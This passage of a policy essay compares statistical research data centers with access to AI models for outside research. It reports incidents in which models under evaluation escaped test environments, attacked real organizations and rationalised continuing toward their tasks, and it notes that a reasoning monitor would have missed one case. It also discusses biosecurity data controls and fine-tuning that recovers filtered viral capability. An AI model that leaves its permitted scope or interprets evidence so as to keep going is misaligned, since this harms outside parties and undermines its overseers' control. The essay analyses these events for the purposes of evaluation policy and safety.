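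Unlike the Census Bureau's suspensions of individual researchers, Anthropic's pause covered outside evaluators who had done nothing wrong. The pause was reasonable while Anthropic did not know how far the problem went, but it shows how much outside testing depends on one company's decision. A provider that disliked an evaluator's findings could cite a security incident to keep testing closed, although there is no sign that Anthropic did so.

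Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out what it now asks of every organization that tests its unreleased models with weaker cyber safeguards:

- The evaluator runs the test in a sealed environment without internet access and verifies this before each evaluation begins.
- Under close human supervision, the evaluator has the model look for ways out of the environment before the real runs start.
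- The evaluator confirms that the exercise has a solution, because agents tend to look elsewhere when it has none.
- The prompt states what the model may and may not touch. It phrases limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment, which may turn out to be false.
- An automatic monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the run. If the model goes out of scope, the monitor alerts a person and ends the run.

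Evaluators can still run tests that need the internet, but they and Anthropic must first determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that leaves its declared scope. This gives Anthropic a say in how realistic an outside test of its own model may be. Anthropic is also preparing similar rules for partners who use Mythos 5 through its trusted-access programs. AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access for each evaluation, and OpenAI announced a review of its terms for outside testers.

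The first condition is familiar from research data centers, where researchers traditionally had no web access. Live monitoring is a bigger change. Evaluators need it because an agent can do harm before it produces any result for an output checker to examine.

One outside group, METR, gained access after the incidents. Anthropic gave it transcripts for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks, and allowed employees to share confidential information with the investigators. In October, Anthropic offered six METR staff access similar to that of its risk assessment team, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. Anthropic can ask METR to redact information in predefined categories but cannot forbid publication. Anthropic also planned three tiers of access for other evaluators.

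### Would isolation have been enough?

One objection is that these were ordinary configuration errors, and that on a properly sealed network an agent under test would be no harder to contain than a set of payroll records. For the tests at Irregular, this is largely right. Anthropic says the four incidents would not have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended. A rule against web access, like the one in the Census Bureau's data centers, would also have prevented them.

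But isolation is harder to maintain when the system being studied looks for ways out. If a technician at a research data center leaves a connection open by mistake, no data leaves until a person uses it. At Irregular, an agent had used such a connection by January, and neither Irregular nor Anthropic noticed until July. The Hugging Face breach shows that even a correctly sealed environment may fail. OpenAI's test gave the models no direct internet access, as ComplexDiscovery explains, but they got out through a previously unknown flaw in the environment's own software.

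The objection also relies on an explanation that Anthropic has withdrawn. In July the company said the incidents were closer to operational failures than model failures, because the models had treated the real systems as part of a simulation. In September it said it had been wrong to make such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on their written reasoning. It now says the models were also at fault, because they interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on and were willing to risk harm to finish the task.

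The evidence comes partly from experiments on the Mythos 5 transcript. Researchers showed fresh copies of the model each piece of information it had received during the incident, one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly recognized such signs in only about 1% of its actions. The researchers then replayed parts of the run with stronger hints that the internet was real. The model acknowledged this more often but mostly carried on. When a line stated outright that the target was a live public system, the model always abandoned its original route to publishing the package, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

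A reminder of which systems were in scope also worked, but its effect faded quickly. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next action, and in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. An evaluator therefore can't rely on one sentence at the start of a run that may last more than 10 hours. In Anthropic's simulation of the incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic ran these tests on its own models, and other AI models graded many of the answers.

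Monitoring has a similar weakness. Although Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behavior, another monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the run, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real. A researcher can also mislead an output checker at a research data center, but the output being checked, such as a table of payroll totals, does not include arguments for releasing it.

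The objection is right that isolation is the most useful precaution. It would have stopped most of these incidents, and evaluators should use it by default. But the objection is wrong about the cause, because even an isolated agent is not as passive as a record.

### What isolation costs

Irregular argues that evaluators sometimes need controlled internet access because real attackers use the internet. A model in a sealed network may fail because it lacks a tool that any criminal could download, and the evaluator would then underestimate how dangerous the model is. Irregular has a commercial interest in running realistic tests and an interest in explaining why its environment was risky. But AISI, which has neither interest, gave its agents internet access for much the same reason.

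Sealing the network limits many tests only slightly. To test whether a model can find flaws in a particular program, the evaluator can put the program and common tools inside the sealed network. AISI already used narrower network controls in all its other evaluations. Sealing is more limiting when the evaluator wants to know whether a model could run a whole attack, because part of that ability is finding targets, information and tools that nobody has prepared.

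Isolation also makes it harder to learn how a model would behave outside. In Anthropic's simulation, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. They might behave well on the real internet, or they might wrongly conclude that it was simulated too, as Mythos 5 did. It is hard to tell which from a sealed test, and an open test could hurt somebody. The economist doesn't have this problem, because the payroll figures are the same whether or not the room has an internet connection.

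Much other research on AI models avoids this problem because it does not require giving the model tools. Examples include reading a model's activations and asking it the eight questions from the emergent misalignment experiments. Sealing the environment barely reduces the realism of these studies, and the model stays where the provider puts it, much as records do. Models therefore differ from records much more when they are agents with tools than when they only produce text.

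### Strangers to the research

A statistical agency can warn the people in its records after a breach, but the evaluators of 2026, like Meta after the LLaMA leak, had no list of who was at risk. The victims included a company whose name resembled one an engineer had made up and a security firm whose scanner had installed the wrong package. Anthropic had to work out from transcripts which organizations its models had attacked, and it was still trying to reach one of the three when it published its first report.

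The harm in the Opus 4.7 incident was partly the kind that data centers try to prevent, since a model had copied data about a company's users. The usual methods, minimum counts and noise, would not have protected those users, because they hide people in a dataset that the researcher is supposed to study, and nobody had meant to study this database.

The maintainer who dealt with AISI's agent had also become a research subject without knowing it. A university psychologist testing how volunteers respond to invented identities would usually need approval from an ethics committee, which would ask about consent and telling the volunteers afterwards. AISI did not plan to deceive anyone, so it had no reason to seek approval. A committee reviewing tests of agents could ask in advance who might be affected if the model acted outside the test, and how the evaluator would find and compensate them. In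 August, The Record reported that significant questions about legal liability and disclosure remained unanswered.

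## Pathogen data: a privacy design reused against a biological hazard

Research data centers protect the privacy of the people and firms described in their records. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke et al., 2026) proposes using them to protect the public from misuse of data about viruses. Someone could train an AI model on this data and use it to design a virus that spreads more easily or makes people sicker. The proposal is therefore a test of whether a data center can keep people from gaining a new capability, as well as prevent disclosure of its records.

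The proposal mainly concerns biological AI models, which learn from DNA or protein sequences by predicting hidden letters, much as a chatbot learns from text. Scientists use them to study and design proteins, and developers typically publish the weights. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of safeguards, says these models cannot recognize a user's intent or refuse a request. Filters also cannot protect a model whose weights are public. Jassi Pannu, who co-wrote the proposal, has said that the concern is not ordinary ChatGPT or Claude, according to Briefly's *The narrow slice of data that worries biosecurity experts*. Because controls on a published model are so weak, the proposal aims to control what future models learn from.

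### The five levels

More than 100 researchers had already endorsed controls on data at a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on the risks of genetic engineering. Bloomfield and colleagues sort biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), based on what an AI model could learn from the data and how much that could contribute to a pandemic. These levels are unrelated to the biosafety levels of laboratories, despite the similar name. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) is a shorter account, published in *Science* for scientists in general.

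| Level | What a model could learn | Who gets access | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Nothing covered by the higher levels | Anyone | Optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Users under managed access | Access logs, download limits, alerts for unusual behavior |
| BDL-2 | Traits such as host range, in virus families that could cause pandemics in animals | Users with an accredited identity | The same, plus hardware keys and watermarks |
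| BDL-3 | Traits such as transmissibility, in virus families likely to infect humans | Users with approval for a particular use | Research data center |
| BDL-4 | What makes variants worse than known viruses, in families likely to cause human pandemics | Users who pass screening in advance | Research data center with further checks, including facial recognition |

Most data would stay at BDL-0. The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards*, a podcast interview with Pannu, puts the restricted share at an estimated 1%.

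At BDL-1 and BDL-2, a researcher can take away a copy of the data. The safeguards at these levels mostly help the supplier notice a suspicious download or trace a leak. For more hazardous data, detection may come too late, because one stolen copy can train any number of models. The upper two levels therefore keep the data inside a research data center.

Some of the safeguards do not work well yet. From BDL-3 upward, the authors ask for confidential computing, which uses special hardware to hide data even from the system's administrators, but they say that doing this throughout a research project is an unsolved problem and "may be very difficult or impossible". Another BDL-3 measure, recognizing users by how they type and move the cursor, requires months of observing each person.

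The definitions also need work. Each level above zero covers data "reasonably anticipated" to give a model certain capabilities. Later in the paper, the authors call the same phrase vague and criticize U.S. rules on dangerous research for asking scientists to apply it. They want regulators to replace it with lists of virus families, data types and quantities. Until that happens, two laboratories could put the same dataset at different levels. In an interview with Lawfare, the authors also discussed how hard it is to classify data by capability rather than simply by pathogen.

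### The Five Safes with a different danger

Bloomfield and colleagues write that the practices of research data centers "map cleanly" onto biosecurity. To test this claim, suppose a virologist wants to train a model that predicts which new variants of a virus will escape existing vaccines. Vaccine makers and attackers would both want to know this in advance.

Under safe data, the virologist would receive only the variables her project requires, as the economist does at the Census Bureau, and where possible she would receive summaries of the sequences instead of the sequences themselves. The center would first classify the data by hazard, which is a new step. An agency can delete firms' names without harming the economist's research because she doesn't need them. Removing detail achieves less here because the virologist needs to know what each mutation does, and that information is what makes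 her data dangerous.

Of the rules research data centers use, those for safe settings carry over best to pathogen data. A virologist would work on isolated machines without inbound internet access and install only approved software. Some existing centers also keep a public log of every job that researchers run on the real data, which would be useful here too. The proposal adds two rules for AI. A center must try to stop anyone from extracting the training data from a finished model, and it must not release the weights of models trained on high-hazard data. Because of the ban on releasing weights, the center doesn't have to test an altered model for every dangerous ability, which nobody can do reliably. However, the ban also means that other scientists can examine the virologist's model only by coming to the center.

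Training a model inside the center also takes far more computing than the economist's regression. The authors cite OpenSAFELY in England and the National COVID Cohort Collaborative in the United States as evidence that research data centers can grow without losing their usefulness. They concede that this experience does not include large AI training runs, and they expect some centers would need special computing clusters or help from the largest cloud companies.

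The proposal combines safe people and safe projects into one item. A center would approve researchers and their institutions under agreements that limit them to public-interest work and prohibit malicious or unduly dangerous aims. It could require training in biosecurity as well as privacy, and software could score the risk of a job before it runs. Asking about danger at this stage is sensible, but combining the two items seems a mistake. The center has to judge the person and the study separately, because an honest virologist can propose a study that is too dangerous to do, and a dishonest one can propose a harmless study to gain access.

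Output checking changes the most. Besides private information, reviewers would look for dangerous genetic sequences, usable laboratory protocols, and advice on improving a pathogen. Checking sequences would be almost as convenient as counting firms, because a center could mechanically compare each sequence with those on a controlled list. Companies that make DNA to order already flag sensitive requests for human review. The test would be less reliable for a new design that resembles nothing on the list. Reviewers would have to rely on expert judgment for protocols and advice.

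The paper also suggests restricting outputs to aggregate measures and statistics, or to text that nobody could act on. Aggregation does more to protect privacy than to reduce biological hazard. For example, the finding that changes in one part of a virus usually help it evade antibodies is an aggregate result, but it may be more useful to an attacker than any single record behind it.

The privacy design therefore carries over to pathogen data, but not cleanly. A center could keep the vetting, the isolated machines and the logs with few changes. It could also keep checking outputs before release, but it would need different reviewers, and they would have a simple rule for only one kind of output.

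### Who decides, and how quickly

Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics, to write the rules for dangerous data. Scientists would classify a dataset before collecting it, and a committee would review their decision by a guaranteed deadline. Anyone who disagreed could appeal to an independent body. The rules would also apply to private companies, unlike many U.S. research rules, which cover only laboratories that accept government money.

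These details come from experience with the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of basic research. Its committees can take months to decide on requests for human genetic data, and scientists have complained that some refusals seemed arbitrary or aimed at disfavored lines of study. The authors also doubt that an agency should regulate the scientists it funds. Their board resembles the independent body that Harrington and Vermeulen wanted for AI models.

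Fast decisions matter most at the start of an epidemic. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post from the University of Virginia, imagines that the levels had been in force in January 2020. Experimental results on how the new virus entered human cells and evaded antibodies might have fallen under BDL-3 or BDL-4, although vaccine designers needed them at once. The proposal would lift restrictions during a significant outbreak, but the post argues that this exception would have been hardest to use in the first weeks, because an expert panel would have had to act before anyone knew how far the virus would spread.

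The timeline supports this criticism. The first genome appeared on January 10, and the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. The vetting process for confidential U.S. statistics can take 12 to 24 weeks, so a laboratory that began a similar process on the day the genome appeared would still have been waiting when the declaration came. Approving vaccine researchers in advance would help established laboratories but not newcomers. An automatic exception, triggered for example by the first cluster of human cases, would be faster, but every false alarm would permanently release some data.

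U.S. policymakers have heard arguments for both more control and more sharing. In December testimony to Congress, Pannu (2025) recommended that the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy draw up a targeted framework for biological data controls. She also recommended giving CAISI, the government's AI testing center, authority to define which biological models pose risks to society. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Treat Biological Data as a Strategic Resource*, by contrast, emphasizes how much AI depends on biological data. Judd's (2026) policy memo tries to satisfy both sides. It proposes a network connecting scattered collections, with broad access to most of them and proportionate controls on sensitive data. It also calls for a single data-use agreement, so that researchers wouldn't have to negotiate separate terms with every collection.

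### Evidence that the data creates the capability

The proposal works only if a model trained without the hazardous data is worse at hazardous tasks. Two developers have tried leaving such data out when training models they published.

The developers of ESM3, a protein model, removed viral sequences and others on a U.S. list of dangerous pathogens and toxins before they trained the public version. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026), this made the model substantially worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but barely affected its predictions for other proteins.

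Evo 2, a DNA model introduced in *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026), was trained on about 9 trillion base pairs, the units of DNA. Its developers left viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, out of the training data. The model performed poorly on viruses that infect humans and produced only random DNA when users asked it to generate such viruses, according to BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year as the largest fully open biological AI*.

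Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, then tested whether further training could restore what the developers had left out. They fine-tuned a version of Evo 2 with 7 billion weights on viruses that infect humans and measured its perplexity, which is roughly the number of options the model is choosing between at each step. DNA has four letters, so random guessing scores 4. On viruses the model had not seen, the median fell from 3.83 to 3.55. A control copy, fine-tuned on viruses that infect bacteria, reached 3.73, and the difference between the two copies was not statistically significant. The copy fine-tuned on human viruses scored 2.16 on the viruses in its training data, so it had learned much more about those particular viruses than about viruses in general.

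Black and colleagues also gave the models the practical task of distinguishing a mutation that helps the COVID-19 virus evade antibodies from one that does not. The fine-tuned model was right about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for chance and about 80% for an existing specialized tool, so the marginal risk on this task was small. Two members of the team had also worked on Evo 2, which could have made them either more lenient or better informed.

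In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), who had no part in developing Evo 2, compared the model's ranking of mutations in human viruses with laboratory measurements. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement, the released model scored 0.034 and a fine-tuned copy 0.164. The higher score is close to that of an older protein model whose developers had not filtered out viruses. Wei and colleagues call the result modest and say it does not show a real-world threat.

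Neither team had a copy of Evo 2 trained with the missing viruses, so neither could measure how much ability the exclusion had removed or how much later came back. Maiwald and colleagues, several of them from AISI, addressed this by training protein models of the same design with and without viral data. In the largest, with 3 billion weights, removing viruses lowered the average agreement with laboratory measurements by 0.124 for viral proteins and hardly changed it for other proteins. One virus family accounted for most of the loss, and some families showed almost none. Fine-tuning reversed nearly all of the loss for less than $80 of computing. The researchers trained only one model of each kind, and their tests measure predictions about viruses, not the ability to cause harm.

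These experiments support the assumption that data creates capability. However, the missing viral sequences were public, so anyone with the skill could put them back. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that filtering in such cases slows or deters misuse but does not block it. The proposal by Bloomfield and colleagues would restrict only newly created data, so it would not have prevented any of these recoveries.

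The experiments also provide little support for the order of the levels. The developers and researchers mainly removed sequences, which the proposal puts at BDL-1 when they come without further information. The strict rules for BDL-3 and BDL-4 assume that measurements of what mutations do are more dangerous than sequences alone. Bloomfield and colleagues describe their levels as hypotheses and acknowledge that several models use sequences alone to predict how well a virus will do. If future models can also learn what mutations do from sequences, research data centers will be restricting the wrong data. Aaron Maiwald and Oliver Crook helped write the proposal and took part in two of the experiments, so more independent tests would be welcome.

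Researchers in this field already check their own outputs for hazards. Maiwald and colleagues did not release their models, filtered data or fine-tuning code. Black and colleagues removed some details of their methods and offer the code only on reasonable request. Wei and colleagues published more, reasoning that the data and programs they used were already public. Each team had an interest in publishing and decided for itself what to release, which an outside reviewer would decide at a research data center.

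### Separable and inseparable hazards

The proposal is plausible because the hazard seems separable, meaning that it comes from a small, identifiable part of the data that can be restricted without losing much else. If the dangerous ability comes from the same data as the useful ones, restricting that data would mean giving up the model.

Maiwald and colleagues provide a rough way to measure the difference. When they enlarged their model from 8 million to 3 billion weights, its agreement with measurements on viral proteins rose by 0.196. Without viruses in the training data, it rose by only 0.071. The filtered model therefore gained

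0.071 / 0.196 ≈ 36%

of the improvement on viral proteins, compared with 99% of the improvement on other proteins. For a perfectly separable hazard, the two figures would be 0% and 100%. For a completely inseparable one, they would be equal. The 36% is uncertain and could plausibly lie anywhere between 13% and 60%, but even 60% is well below 99%.

The separation was incomplete in other ways. Further training on harmless data that had passed the filter restored about a third of the lost performance on one set of tests and 63% on another. Wei and colleagues found information about viral mutations in Evo 2's internal values before any fine-tuning, although the developers had excluded those viruses from the training data. Locking up the viral data would make a biological model less capable with viruses, but the model would still contain some information about them.

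Hazardous data is harder to separate out for a general-purpose model. A developer can remove viruses from a DNA database by name because each sequence is labeled with the organism it came from, but web pages have no similar label for dangerous content. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) notes that exclusion means dropping large amounts of data, while the most competitive AI systems rely on all the data available.

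But hazards in general-purpose models are sometimes separable. Maiwald and colleagues cite experiments in which developers filtered the text used to train language models. The models became worse at answering dangerous questions but kept most of their other abilities. For one model with 6.9 billion weights, undoing the filter's effect took far more training than undoing ordinary refusal training, though it would still cost less than $100. Someone could also put the missing information in the prompt instead of retraining the model.

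Another technique steers knowledge of a dangerous subject into a small part of the model during training. The developer can then release a version without that part to the public and keep the complete version for trusted users. This would be a better basis for research access than the division between Fable and Mythos, since Fable still has the dangerous capability, with classifiers restricting its use. A research data center could give most visitors the public version and reserve the complete one for those who study the danger.

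Filtering training data probably works better for knowledge of biological viruses than for computer security. A model learns to find flaws in software partly by learning to program, so filtering out everything that contributes to this ability might make the model a poor programmer.

Even when a hazard can be separated out, only the developer can do it, and mostly before or during training. The pathogen proposal restricts data before anyone has trained a model on it. Researchers who want to study a frontier model need access to one that has already been trained, and if its developer took no steps to separate the hazard, a research data center has no dangerous dataset to restrict. Outsiders may not even know whether a developer took these steps. *The time window before biological AI spreads* warns that when a biological model's training data are inaccessible, outsiders cannot easily judge what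 the model can do. They face the same problem when a provider says it has filtered its data, unless it lets somebody check what it removed.

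## The National AI Research Resource and commercial services: who pays for the computing

Using a research data center costs money even when the analysis, such as a regression on payroll records, takes very little computing. Somebody has to pay for the room, the staff and the security, and researchers often pay part of the bill. This weakens the claim that cost separates the two kinds of access, which assumes that research data centers are cheap to use.

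### What a research data center charges

The economist who studies small manufacturers pays the Census Bureau nothing directly. According to the Bureau's *FSRDC Network Fees* (2025), its partner institutions reimburse it for each center's administrator and for output checking, and may pass these costs on to researchers. The customary charge is $15,000 to $20,000 per project per year, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Data Access Fees*, although Pennsylvania's own researchers use its center for free. A three-year study could therefore cost the economist anywhere from nothing to $60,000, depending on the university.

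Other agencies add their own fees. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) expects its fiscal year 2027 fees to be $7,744 for a project's first year and $2,032 for a later year. The National Center for Health Statistics charges at least $3,000 per project and may charge another $1,800 for a researcher's clearance. It also charges researchers who amend a proposal more than twice in three years, according to the CDC's *Fees and Invoicing*.

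Medicare records are much more expensive. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) offers them through an online research data center. For full access, each user pays $22,000 in the first year and the project pays another $18,000, according to CMS's *Chronic Conditions Warehouse (CCW) Virtual Research Data Center (VRDC) Fees* (2026). Renewal costs $15,000 per user and $13,000 per project. Two researchers working for three years would pay $62,000 in the first year and $43,000 in each of the next two, or $148,000 in total. The project fee includes a fixed amount of computing, and CMS charges extra for more. CMS also offers a cluster for machine learning.

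Cost already keeps some researchers out of research data centers. America's DataHub Consortium's *FSRDC Access Topic* (2023) describes a planned pilot to fund users from outside the big research universities because of "known cost barriers". Canada has gone further, and its network of research data centers or the university pays the C$3,620 fee for an ordinary academic project, according to CRDCN's *Access and fee-for-service (AFFS) policy*.

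### The bills for three AI studies

Fine-tuning a small commercial model can cost less than $40. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's service to train GPT-4o-mini on two sets of 14,624 harmless questions and answers, to test whether this would make the model more likely to fulfil unsafe requests. A training run cost $17.42 on one set and $37.95 on the other, which had longer texts.

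Even these prices affected the experiment, because the team repeated the training only on the cheaper dataset. A single run can miss variation between random seeds. In the team's tests with open models, copies of one small model fulfilled between 73% and 82% of the unsafe requests after four passes through the more expensive dataset, depending on the seed. Repetition would have been harder to afford with a larger model. OpenAI charged $3 per million tokens (the pieces of words by which providers measure text) to train GPT-4o-mini and charges $25 for GPT-4.1. At the GPT-4.1 rate, the same two runs would cost about $145 and $316.

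Reinforcement learning costs more. The model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens the behavior that earned high grades. In August 2026 OpenAI charged $100 per hour to train its o4-mini model this way, according to its *Billing guide for the Reinforcement Fine Tuning API*. The guide's example is a four-hour run for $400, so five runs with different seeds would cost $2,000. If another OpenAI model grades the answers, the customer pays for that too. Hard problems also take longer, which raises the price of studying how a model reasons at length. By November OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*, no longer included the option.

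Long tests of agents cost much more. Epoch AI, an organization that tracks AI progress, gave agents 68 open mathematical problems, with a budget of $300 and up to 72 hours for each attempt. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved two in the official run. Epoch then made further attempts with larger budgets, which raised the total to five. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000 in computing. The successful ones accounted for only about $4,600, or 2%, but nobody could have identified them in advance.

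Epoch also had to start testing Astra before OpenAI had released the model or published its price, so Epoch's software counted spending at an older model's rates. Astra turned out to be about twice as expensive. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports that attempts that appeared to stop at $300 had actually used $545 to $572. Other outsiders who test unreleased models may face the same problem when they plan a budget.

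Safety testing can waste money, as mathematics can, because the behavior of interest may be rare. In Anthropic's review of its cyber evaluations, a model entered real systems in about one run in 23,500. An evaluator would need about 70,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing such an event. At $10 a run, that would cost about $700,000, with a 5% chance of seeing nothing.

OpenAI charges 40% less for eligible background requests to GPT-6.2 Astra and some other models if the requests can wait up to eight hours. The discount suits a study that sends 10,000 separate questions. An agent can't use it so easily, because each step depends on the one before. If an agent made 1,000 requests in a row and each took the full eight hours, the run would last 11 months.

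These prices don't rise with the depth of access. The Epoch test needed only sampling, the shallowest kind of access on Bucknall and Trager's list, but it cost thousands of times as much as a small fine-tuning run. So if a provider cites expense when it refuses to allow fine-tuning or access to activations, some people may not accept that reason.

Two people using Medicare records can spend more than most fine-tuning studies would, so total cost doesn't separate research data centers from AI research either. The remaining difference is the cost of each additional result. Once the economist has paid for her year, she can try ten versions of a regression for almost nothing more, while Fraser and colleagues paid again for every run.

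### Why hosting can cost more than training

An altered model continues to occupy machines after training ends, for as long as someone might want to query it. Large models must stay in the memory of accelerators, the specialized chips that run them, because loading the weights from disk for each query would be far too slow.

Take a model with 1.05 trillion weights, roughly the size of Kimi K2, an open model that SiliconANGLE (2025) describes as having one trillion. At one byte per weight, it takes up 1.05 terabytes, or 1,050 gigabytes. An accelerator with 141 gigabytes of memory holds only a fraction of this. Since

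1,050 / 141 ≈ 7.4

the model needs at least eight. Running them through a 30-day month takes

8 × 24 × 30 = 5,760 accelerator-hours.

Rental prices vary with the supplier and the length of the contract. At an assumed $3 per accelerator-hour, renting the eight accelerators for the month costs $17,280, and each extra dollar on the hourly rate adds $5,760. The cost is the same however many questions researchers send. The $37.95 that Fraser and colleagues paid for their more expensive training run would keep this model available for about 95 minutes, at $24 an hour for all eight accelerators.

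By the same arithmetic, keeping an altered model of this size continuously available for five years, as suggested earlier, would cost about $1.05 million. If the provider instead loaded it for three weeks a year and let researchers book time, the five years would cost about $60,000. That is still a lot of money for one model, but a provider could plausibly pay it for an important result.

### Many researchers on one copy

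Most altered models don't need machines of their own. LoRA, the method described earlier, trains only a small correction, which engineers call an adapter. When a question reaches one layer of the model as a list of numbers x, the altered layer computes

y = W·x + s · B·(A·x)

The first term uses the original weights W, which are the same for everyone. A server can therefore keep one copy of W, calculate W·x for many researchers' questions together, and then add each researcher's own correction from the much smaller tables A and B.

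In the example above, the eight accelerators have 1,128 gigabytes of memory, which leaves 78 after the model is loaded. If each adapter has a billion numbers at two bytes each, twenty adapters take 40 gigabytes, leaving 38 for the conversations in progress. Other adapters can stay on an ordinary disk until someone needs them. Twenty researchers who share the machines pay $864 each for the month, or $17,280 in total. Twenty separate copies of the model would need 160 accelerators and cost $345,600.

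Companies already sell this kind of training. Tinker, a service from Thinking Machines, trains LoRA adapters for open models on the company's own clusters and lets customers download the results, according to Sacra's *Thinking Machines*. Huynh (2026) reports in *Tinker Model Pricing*, on the blog of the cloud company Beam, that training an eight-billion-weight model on Tinker has cost $0.44 per million tokens since July 2026. He estimates that renting the chips directly would be two to four times cheaper for small models, though his employer has an interest in that comparison.

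OpenAI's price list also suggests some sharing of machines between models. Customers with a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 pay for the tokens they use, with no listed hourly charge for keeping the model ready. While other customers are using the original GPT-4.1, a researcher's version adds little to the cost of running it. But once the provider retires the original, the researchers are the only users left and must cover the whole cost of the machines.

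Sharing one copy of a model has other limits. A study that retrains all the weights needs its own copy. Twenty researchers can share eight accelerators only if they don't all run long agent tests at once. The server also has to keep each group's adapter and questions hidden from the other groups, which research data centers are used to doing when several teams share computers.

### Public programs and company credits

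The largest public program for AI research computing in the United States is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which the National Science Foundation (NSF) launched as a pilot in January 2024. It gives researchers time on government supercomputers and on machines that companies contribute. Nvidia pledged $30 million in computing and software, and Microsoft pledged $20 million in cloud credits. The first awards, in May 2024, went to 35 projects.

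Researchers can use these machines to train or study open models, but not closed ones, because they don't have the weights. For access to closed models, the pilot relied on gifts from providers. OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for research on safety, evaluation and the social effects of AI, which would pay for four or five projects the size of Epoch's. Anthropic offered access to Claude for ten researchers working on climate change. Both gifts were for hosted access, without weights or activations.

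The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), led by Northeastern University with $9 million from the NSF, does provide access to a model's internals. It keeps large open models running on shared machines. A researcher sends NDIF a short program that reads or changes a model's activations and gets back the result. Her changes affect only her own request, which lets many people experiment on one copy of the model at the same time.

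This is close to Shevlane's suggestion that researchers send code to a model they do not possess. But NDIF hosts models whose weights anyone may download, and its users need it because few universities have the machines to run such models. It therefore shows that an outside body can solve the problem of cost for interpretability research, but not whether the same arrangement could protect a closed model from theft.

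Providers also give researchers credits directly. OpenAI's program for researchers has offered up to $1,000 per project, the same amount that Harrington and Vermeulen found at Anthropic. That would cover 26 of the more expensive runs by Fraser and colleagues, or three attempts at one of Epoch's problems. The credits help with a small study of a model's answers but are nearly useless for a long agent evaluation.

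So a researcher who can't pay can get help studying the internals of an open model or the outputs of a closed one, but none of these programs gives her access to a closed model's internals.

### Choosing between good projects

The Census Bureau can approve every proposal that meets its criteria, as far as its staff and workstations allow, because one researcher's use of the data doesn't leave less for others.

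Because computing is expensive, a public program has to choose between proposals. Suppose that a program owns 64 accelerators, and 20 groups each want a private copy of the trillion-weight model. The program can serve only eight groups, even if all 20 proposals are safe and worthwhile. The Five Safes doesn't help with this choice, because it is a checklist for judging whether a project is appropriate, not whether it is better than another. A technical reviewer should first check which groups could manage with an adapter, since all 20 might then fit on one copy. Someone then has to rank the remaining projects by scientific merit.

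If the provider pays for the computing, it will probably also rank the requests for it. It could then avoid awkward research, such as a study of whether its model deceives users, by saying that the credits have run out instead of objecting to the study. Anthropic's gift to the NAIRR pilot supported climate research, which is worthwhile but unlikely to reveal much about the flaws in Claude. However, OpenAI's gift was partly for safety research, and its credits helped pay for the emergent misalignment experiments, which made GPT-4o look bad.

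Researchers who pay for access are still subject to the provider's control. Fraser and colleagues were paying customers who worked for Canada's National Research Council, on behalf of the country's AI safety institute. Partway through their work on GPT-4o-mini, they received a warning that OpenAI had flagged their account for political campaigning, probably because of ten questions in a standard safety test. They couldn't resolve the matter before their deadline, so they finished without those questions.

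Astronomers have allocated time on scarce machines for decades, and their arrangements are a better precedent for that one problem than research data centers. In October 2024 they asked for about 78,000 hours on the James Webb Space Telescope, roughly nine times what was available. Panels of other astronomers rank the proposals without seeing who wrote them. The director reserves some time for urgent observations, such as those of a comet discovered after the proposal deadline.

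Synchrotrons produce intense X-rays for studying materials and proteins. The American national laboratories that run them generally charge nothing to scientists who will publish their results, while a company that wants to keep its results private pays the full cost. Staff review each experiment's safety separately from its scientific merit, so they can reject a strong proposal if the sample is too dangerous. CMS has a milder version of the pricing rule, charging "innovators" a first-year project fee of $35,000 and researchers $18,000.

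An AI access program could copy most of this. Outside scientists would rank the proposals, and the provider would advise only on hazards and on what its systems can do. Two changes seem necessary. The panels should reserve some computing for repeating earlier studies, because reviewers may find such proposals dull, and the correction to the emergent misalignment work came from repeating an earlier study. The panels would also have to work much faster than astronomers do, because an annual competition would award time on models that few people still used. OpenAI was selling GPT-6.2 Astra by late November, less than three months after Epoch published its results for GPT-6 Astra.

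The observatory precedent fails because an AI provider owns the models being studied and can be harmed by unflattering findings, while an observatory has no such stake in the galaxies it observes. An observatory also has no paying customers who want the same hours, whereas a busy provider gives up revenue for each accelerator it lends to research.

### Whether more money would remove the difference

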